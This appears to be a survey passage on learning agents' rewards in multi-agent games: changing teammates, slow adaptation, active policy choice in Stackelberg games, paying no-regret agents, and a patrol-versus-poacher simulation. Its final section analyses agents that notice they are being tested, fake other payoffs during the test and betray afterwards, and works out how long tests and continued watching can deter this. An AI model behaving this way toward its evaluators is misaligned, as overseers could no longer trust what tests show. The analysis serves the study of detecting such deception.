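### Using a new teammate as a new environment

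Freihaut and Ramponi apply the rank condition to games in their Theorem 4.1. A new teammate changes an agent's averaged transitions, so the agent faces different dynamics even though the underlying transition law is the same. They suggest that changing teammates can be less restrictive than finding a new environment. By the theorem, behaviour with two teammates identifies the averaged reward up to a constant if the averaged transitions satisfy the rank condition and the averaged reward is the same with both teammates.

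The second premise rarely holds. If q_1 and q_2 are the teammates' policies, it requires

Σ_b [q_1(b|s) − q_2(b|s)] r_i(s,a,b) = 0

for every state s and every action a. In the running example, agent 1's averaged reward for Left is 0.4 with a partner who picks Left 70 percent of the time and −0.6 with one who does so 20 percent of the time. When a teammate has only two actions, the premise forces the agent's reward to ignore the teammate's action in every state where the two policies differ. With more actions it can hold by coincidence, or because the teammates differ only in how they choose among actions that the agent regards as equivalent. But then a third teammate could still produce a different average.

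The theorem suits an agent whose reward depends on its teammates' actions only through their outcomes. A courier who is paid per delivery may work with one colleague who clears the road and another who blocks it. The colleagues change how likely the courier is to arrive but not the reward for arriving, so they can serve as two environments. Liu and Lin likewise find that one law and two policies can identify a reward that ignores the others' actions. They also prove that new teammates never remove the shaping ambiguity, but that proof is for unrestricted rewards, which can absorb shaping terms that the courier's reward cannot.

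An observer who wrongly assumes that the averaged rewards are equal may be able to detect the mistake. When the rank condition holds, the |S||A| equations outnumber the independent ones by at least one, so if the averaged rewards differ, usually no pair of value functions satisfies all the equations.

### Loyalty, habit and other changes between settings

All these results assume that the agent's reward stays the same across settings and that the agent has adapted to each one. Either assumption can fail without leaving any sign in the data.

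Suppose agent 2 likes to match its friend, who picks Left 90 percent of the time, and likes to mismatch a stranger, who picks Left 10 percent of the time. At temperature 1, it picks Left 83.2 percent of the time with each of them. An observer who assumes one reward for both partners solves

0.9x + 0.1y = 1.6

0.1x + 0.9y = 1.6

and gets x = y = 1.6. The observer concludes that agent 2 simply likes Left and doesn't care about its partner, when in fact it helps one and works against the other. Watching a single partner change its policy avoids this error, provided that agent 2's attitude to that partner stays the same.

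Habit can produce the same equations. Suppose a cooperative agent 2 has learned to play with a partner who picks Left 90 percent of the time, and keeps playing the same way after the partner drops to 10 percent. The observer again finds x = y = 1.6. If agent 2 has adapted halfway and acts as though its partner picks Left half the time, the second equation has 0 on the right, and x − y comes out as 2 instead of 4. Slow adaptation therefore makes both friendly and hostile agents look more indifferent than they are. Discarding the rounds just after a change and checking that agent 2's frequencies have settled helps, but an agent that never notices the change also has settled frequencies.

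Extra policies provide only a partial check. Two policies give two equations for x and y, which always have a solution. When agent 2's log odds are plotted against p, the value under a third policy must lie on the straight line through the first two, and a change in agent 2's reward would usually move it off that line. An agent that never adapts would still pass the check, because its log odds are the same at every p.

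Rolland and colleagues suggest that economists could observe one agent in an environment that changes over time, as long as its reward stays fixed and it adapts to each change. Such changes are hard to find, as the airline data show. Fuel cost 36 percent more in the second period than in the first, which directly affects what American earns from a flight. The groups also contain different mixtures of routes. Liu and Lin point out that if the kinds of market differ between groups, a rival's average policy will appear to vary even if it treats each kind of market the same way everywhere. Such variation gives no information about payoffs, because the payoff being averaged changes too. They do not test whether American's payoffs stay fixed across the groups, and say that the assumption does not hold exactly. Bergerault and colleagues instead have the learner vary its own policy and watch how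 the other agent responds, so they do not rely on changes that happen to occur.

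## Choosing interventions: committing to policies and paying the agents

When agent 1 picks Left 51 percent of the time, it takes about 5,800 rounds to tell a cooperative agent 2 from a hostile one. If an observer takes agent 1's place and picks Left every time, four rounds are enough.

Choosing the policy also removes doubt about why it changed. In the airline data, fuel prices and routes changed too, so a change in American's behaviour could have had several causes. An experimenter can try its policies in random order, so that any correlation between them and other conditions is due to chance.

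An experimenter can also reach states that ordinary play avoids. In the vault example, agent 1 never hands over the key under Nash play, so nobody sees what agent 2 would do with it. The experimenter can hand it over once, accept the loss, and observe what agent 2 does.

### Knowing a reward well enough to act on it

Bergerault and colleagues study a repeated Stackelberg game, in which the follower knows the leader's policy when it chooses. Their model therefore excludes the slow adaptation that made agents look indifferent in the previous section.

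Write μ for the leader's policy, ν_μ for the follower's logit response to it, and r_1(a,b) for the leader's reward when it plays a and the follower plays b. The leader's expected reward is

J(μ) = Σ_a Σ_b μ(a) ν_μ(b) r_1(a,b)

A leader with an estimate of the follower's reward commits to the policy μ̂ that would be best if the estimate were right. The leader's loss is max_μ J(μ) − J(μ̂), where J is the leader's payoff under the follower's true responses. The follower's reward is strategically identifiable if data of the stated kind can make this loss arbitrarily small.

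This requires less than identifying the follower's reward up to a constant. The leader doesn't need to know any part of the reward that never affects the follower's choices, such as a term in a one-shot game that doesn't depend on the follower's own action.

Even this weaker goal can be out of reach for a leader who never changes its policy. Suppose agent 1 leads and earns 1 whenever agent 2 picks Left, regardless of its own choice. At temperature 1, a cooperative agent 2 picks Left 88.1 percent of the time if agent 1 commits to Left, and a hostile agent 2 picks Left equally often if agent 1 commits to Right. If agent 1 has only played 50/50, it can't tell which version it faces, because both respond 50/50. Whatever policy it now chooses, its losses relative to the best policy for each case add up to 0.762, so it loses at least 0.381 in one of them.

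The impossibility proof in Bergerault and colleagues uses the same pair of followers on a smaller scale. For any fixed policy of the leader, they construct one follower that tends to match and one that tends to mismatch, with private preferences that make both exactly indifferent at that policy. The leader therefore can't rule out such a pair by choosing its one policy carefully.

### Choosing the most informative policy

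Their algorithm assumes a one-shot game, a known temperature and a follower whose reward is a weighted sum of d known features. It begins with a warm-up, in which the leader decides, before seeing any responses, how many rounds to play each action so that the responses will give information about every combination of weights that can affect the follower's choices. The leader then plays those rounds and finds the weights that make the recorded responses most probable.

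The leader then repeats a cycle K times. For each policy it could commit to, it calculates how much it expects to learn about the weights from one more response, giving more value to information about combinations of weights it knows little about so far. It commits to the most informative policy by this measure, records the follower's action and estimates the weights again. After the last cycle, it computes its best policy against the estimated follower.

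The calculation uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the responses change with the weights. In the running example, the unknown weights are x and y, agent 2's gains from picking Left instead of Right when agent 1 picks Left and when it picks Right. Suppose agent 1 has picked Left 90 percent of the time for many rounds, and its current estimate is that agent 2 is cooperative, with x = 2 and y = −2. The value of next picking Left with probability p is then roughly proportional to

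(p − 0.9)² π(1 − π)

where π is the estimated probability that agent 2 responds with Left.

| Agent 1 picks Left | Estimated π | Value of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.832 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.040 |
| 12% | 0.179 | 0.090 |
| 0% | 0.119 | 0.085 |

The leader would learn almost nothing from another round at 90 percent, because it already knows 0.9x + 0.1y. The best choice is about 12 percent. Zero percent would differ more from past policies, but agent 2's response would be so predictable that the leader would learn slightly less from it.

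Bergerault and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the leader's loss after K cycles is at most of order R·d/√K, up to logarithmic factors, where R is the leader's largest reward. They also construct a game in which no method, even an adaptive one, can guarantee an average loss below R√(d/K)/44. Both bounds shrink as 1/√K, so halving the loss takes about four times as many cycles and no algorithm can improve on that rate, but a gap of order √d remains between them. The paper also states a bound of order √(d/K) on the algorithm's average loss, but this doesn't follow from the high-probability bound.

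The warm-up is the weak point of the theory because its required length grows exponentially with the size of the follower's rewards relative to the temperature. When the rewards are relatively large, the follower is nearly deterministic and rarely takes the actions that would show how it ranks them.

### Patrols and poachers

Their main experiment simulates Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a benchmark game built from records of elephant movements. The game divides the park into a five-by-five grid with 23 accessible squares. The rangers commit to probabilities over 23 ten-step patrol schedules, and a poacher then picks one of the 23 squares. The features of the poacher's reward are the value v of the square, the fraction c of it that the patrol covers, and their product. The true reward is proportional to v(1 − 2c/3), so full coverage removes two thirds of a square's value to the poacher.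 The algorithm is given the features but not their weights.

Each method ran with 50 random seeds and up to 1,600 poacher actions. Two of the alternatives also had a leader that interacted with the poacher, but one leader kept a single random policy and the other drew a new random one every round. Three others learned from samples of play at a precomputed equilibrium.

The active method roughly matched or beat every method it was compared with. On the rangers' original objective, the best of the methods that used equilibrium play came close to it. The active method had a clearer advantage when the researchers reused the learned reward for ten other patrol objectives, which they had picked from 500 candidates to be as different as possible. The warm-up made little difference, although the theory requires it.

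The simulated poacher follows the assumed model exactly, including its temperature. The poacher's reward is also easy to identify in this game, because responses to a single patrol policy give 22 independent log odds for only three weights. With unlimited data, a fixed policy would therefore usually be enough. The experiment shows that choosing policies improves precision, but it does not test the impossibility result, which rests on the proof.

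A smaller experiment shows how large the gain in precision can be. The leader has m actions, and the follower's choice affects its own reward only if the leader plays the first. With m = 10 and the paper's temperature of 0.5, one response to that action carries about 42 times as much information as one response to a policy that plays all ten equally often. Bergerault and colleagues found that their algorithm learned the reward quickly while the random policies did poorly, and that the difference grew with m. A leader who cared only about immediate reward might never learn the follower's reward, since every other action guarantees it 0.75. The first action gives it 0.88 on average, but only 0.5 if the follower is indifferent.

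### Learning while earning

The algorithm above ignores what the leader loses while it experiments. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, treat both cases. Their leader commits to a single action, which the follower sees before giving a logit response. The leader knows the temperature and the form of the follower's cost function, but not its parameters. If learning is free, it takes the action with the most Fisher information about them. If not, it minimises

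expected cost − ρ_t × information

where the weight ρ_t shrinks to zero over time, so the leader experiments early and mostly exploits what it knows later.

The parameter estimates provably converge to the truth under both rules. When the costs are quadratic, the leader's action under the second rule also converges to the best action against the true follower, and in simulations it converged faster than the action of a leader who didn't explore.

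But the proofs assume that the follower's response to any single leader action is enough to identify the parameters. This rules out cases like the running example, where intervention is necessary because agent 2's responses to Left reveal x but give no information about y. Under this assumption, a good choice of action makes the estimates more precise, but even a bad choice would eventually identify the parameters.

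### Interaction over many states

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to Markov games. A learner plays alongside an agent whose reward it doesn't know. It repeatedly collects trajectories, fits a reward that makes them probable, and adjusts its own policy to increase its return. Each adjustment changes the policy the other agent responds to, so its responses can provide new information about its reward.

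Some earlier work on this problem, including a 2022 paper by Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis on cooperative games, assumed that both parties share one reward, while other work assumed exactly opposite rewards. Mao and colleagues allow any relation between the two rewards. In their navigation task with a robot and a human, their learner's return was −21.09, close to the −20.22 it could achieve if both rewards were known, while a method that assumed a shared reward got −54.20. In a StarCraft task where the agents did share a reward, their learner got 18.87, compared with 19.01 when the rewards were known and 18.94 for the method that assumed a shared reward.

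Their guarantee is that the average squared gradient of the learner's objective falls in proportion to 1/√K over K iterations, so the search settles at a point where small changes no longer improve the objective. The fitted reward there need not be the true one, and a penalty on large parameters helps choose among rewards that fit equally well. The learner also picks its policies to earn reward, and its objective has no term for gaining information, so it may never try the policy that would distinguish a friendly agent from a hostile one.

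In October 2026, Bergerault and colleagues listed extending their guarantees to dynamic games as an open problem. A leader would have to plan both which states to visit and which policies to try, and estimate rewards from trajectories without assuming that the follower is short-sighted. But the leader would not need to resolve the shaping ambiguity if the goal is only to act well and the transition law stays the same.

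### Paying the agents

Someone who doesn't play can still intervene by paying the agents. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang and colleagues consider a principal who watches a repeated one-shot game and adds to each agent's reward a payment that depends on that agent's own action. They assume only that the agents learn without regret, not that they follow an equilibrium or a logit model. Learning without regret means that each agent's average shortfall from the best single action in hindsight shrinks to zero, as it does for many standard learning algorithms.

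Payments also provide a unit. The principal measures every reward in money, without having to know a temperature.

With a best-responding agent, the principal could raise the payment for the action the agent chooses less often until the agent switched. This method is unreliable with a learning agent, whose choices also depend on past rewards. Suppose Left is worth 0.4 more per round than Right to an agent that favours whichever action has the higher cumulative reward. After 1,000 rounds without payments, Left is ahead by 400. If the principal now pays 0.5 for Right, Right gains on Left by only 0.1 a round and needs 4,000 rounds to catch up. A principal who stopped after 1,000 rounds of payments would wrongly conclude that the difference exceeds 0.5.

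Lin and Chen (2024) explain in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* that a no-regret agent approximately best-responds to a leader's strategy if it stays fixed, but not necessarily if it changes over time. Bergerault and colleagues need a follower that responds anew to each policy, so their guarantee doesn't extend to every no-regret agent.

Zhang and colleagues solve the memory problem by having the principal play a zero-sum game against the agent. The agent tries to maximise its reward plus payment, and the principal tries to minimise the same total. The payments for the agent's m actions must lie between 0 and 2 and add up to m. If u(a) is the agent's reward for action a, measured from its average over all actions, the only equilibrium payments are

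p(a) = 1 − u(a)

Every action then brings the agent the same total. Under any other payments some action would bring more, and the agent would take it.

In the example, u is 0.2 for Left and −0.2 for Right. If the principal pays 1 for each, the agent prefers Left, so the principal shifts money from Left to Right. At payments of 0.8 for Left and 1.2 for Right, u plus the payment is 1 for both, and the difference between the payments, 0.4, equals the agent's preference for Left.

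The principal can reach the equilibrium without knowing u. After each round, it lowers the payment for each action in proportion to how often the agent took it, then raises all the payments equally to restore their sum. If the agent has a memory, both the agent and the payments will overshoot, but the average payments over time still converge to the equilibrium. For an agent that responds to cumulative rewards, this happens because if the payments favoured one action on average, that action's lead would grow without limit, and the principal would cut the payment for it.

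To reach precision ε with one agent, this takes on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds, where C√T bounds the agent's regret over T rounds. With several agents, the number of rounds is polynomial in the number of joint actions and still proportional to 1/ε². Any method needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds, so the dependence on ε is the best possible. The minimum total payment is proportional to the minimum number of rounds, so it also grows as 1/ε².

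### Private signals and what payments leave hidden

With several agents, the principal also sends each one a private signal. To study agent 2, the principal tells agent 1 which action to take and pays it 2 for obeying, which is enough because all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The principal sends agent 2 a special signal and runs the payment game with that agent. It then changes agent 1's instruction and repeats the process.

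The signals also keep an agent's past performance from loosening the limits on its later behaviour, because Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent has low regret separately for every signal it may receive. If regret were only low overall, an agent could do so well while the principal was studying the others that the assumption would not limit its behaviour for a long time afterwards.

In a rescaled version of the running example, a cooperative agent 2 gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, while a hostile one gets 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. The table gives the payments for Left and Right at which the game with agent 2 settles. It also includes an agent 2 that values Left at 1 and Right at 0, whatever agent 1 does.

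| Agent 1's instruction | Cooperative | Hostile | Likes Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Right | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.5 |

The principal learns agent 2's preference against each of agent 1's actions directly, without the averaging that keeps a passive observer from recovering it. However, it has to run the payment game once for each agent and each joint action of the others, which comes to 1,280 times with five agents and four actions each.

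Payments still don't reveal the terms in an agent's reward that don't depend on its own action. The principal can steer the agents towards an outcome without knowing these terms, and Zhang and colleagues show how to do this with the learned rewards. But the principal would need them to tell whether agent 2 is glad when agent 1 does well. To measure how much agent 2 cares about this, the principal would have to change the game itself, for instance by letting agent 2 decide whether agent 1 receives a prize.

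### Agents that know someone is testing them

All these guarantees assume that the agent responds to its current incentives or follows a no-regret learning rule. A far-sighted agent may notice that someone is studying it and choose its responses to influence what the observer concludes.

In the payment game, such deception does not lower an agent's average payoff in the long run. Suppose agent 2 is hostile and agent 1 obeys the instruction to pick Left. If agent 2 plays honestly, the payments settle at 1.5 for Left and 0.5 for Right, and either action gives it 1.5 in total. To pass as cooperative, it has to bring the payments to 0.5 for Left and 1.5 for Right, then pick each action half the time. Left then gives it 0.5 in total and Right gives it 2.5, which again averages 1.5.

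The no-regret assumption rules out this agent, because it would have earned 1 more per round by always picking Right at the payments the principal actually offered. But the principal would have cut those payments if the agent had always picked Right. The agent therefore loses nothing by violating the assumption, and even a small later benefit would make the deception worthwhile.

A leader who commits to a policy can also be deceived. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes a follower that consistently behaves as if it had different payoffs, so the leader learns the best strategy against the wrong payoffs. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, work out how much the follower can gain. One of their examples can be read as a bargain in which the leader demands or yields and the follower accepts or refuses.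 The leader gets 1 if it demands and the follower accepts, and 0 otherwise. The follower gets 1 if it accepts when the leader yields, 0 if it accepts a demand, and a fixed amount if it refuses.

Suppose refusing is really worth 0.1 to the follower. The follower accepts as long as the leader yields at least 10 percent of the time, so the leader demands 90 percent of the time and gets 0.9, leaving the follower 0.1. If the follower always acts as though refusing were worth 0.9, the leader learns to demand only 10 percent of the time and gets 0.1, leaving the follower 0.9.

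A deceptive follower answers exactly as an honest follower with other payoffs would, so the leader cannot detect the deception by asking more queries. Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can induce any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The follower can also efficiently compute which false payoffs are best for it.

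The maximin value gives the leader some protection, and in the running example it gives a lot. A hostile agent 2 that imitates a cooperative one forever has to keep matching agent 1, so it does agent 1 no harm. The protection fails if agent 2 stops imitating once the test is over. Agent 1 then commits to Left, agent 2 switches to Right, and agent 1 gets −1 a round, although it could have guaranteed itself an average of 0 by playing 50/50.

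Whether imitation benefits a hostile agent 2 depends on how long the test lasts and what follows it. Suppose agent 1 picks Left throughout a test of N rounds. An honest hostile agent 2 earns 1 a round during the test and nothing later, because agent 1 then protects itself by playing 50/50. An imitator earns −1 a round during the test, then 1 a round for as long as agent 1 trusts it. If agent 1 trusts it forever, imitation gives a higher discounted total than honesty when gamma^N exceeds 2/3. The table gives the shortest test that removes this advantage.

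| Agent 2's discount factor | Agent 1 trusts it for ever | Agent 1 stops after ten mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 rounds | 3 rounds |
| 0.99 | 41 rounds | 5 rounds |
| 0.999 | 406 rounds | 5 rounds |

A long test deters an impatient agent from imitating. With a patient agent, continuing to watch after the test is much more efficient than lengthening it. Mixing tests into ordinary play would also help, because an agent that can't tell them apart has to imitate all the time. Under Chen and colleagues' second rule, exploration fades on a schedule, so a follower that knows the schedule can wait for exploration to end.

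Continued watching works only if each betrayal brings agent 2 a small reward. If a single betrayal brings it a reward of 100 at once, and its discount factor is 0.99, agent 2 again has reason to imitate through any test of up to 40 rounds, even if agent 1 never trusts it afterwards.
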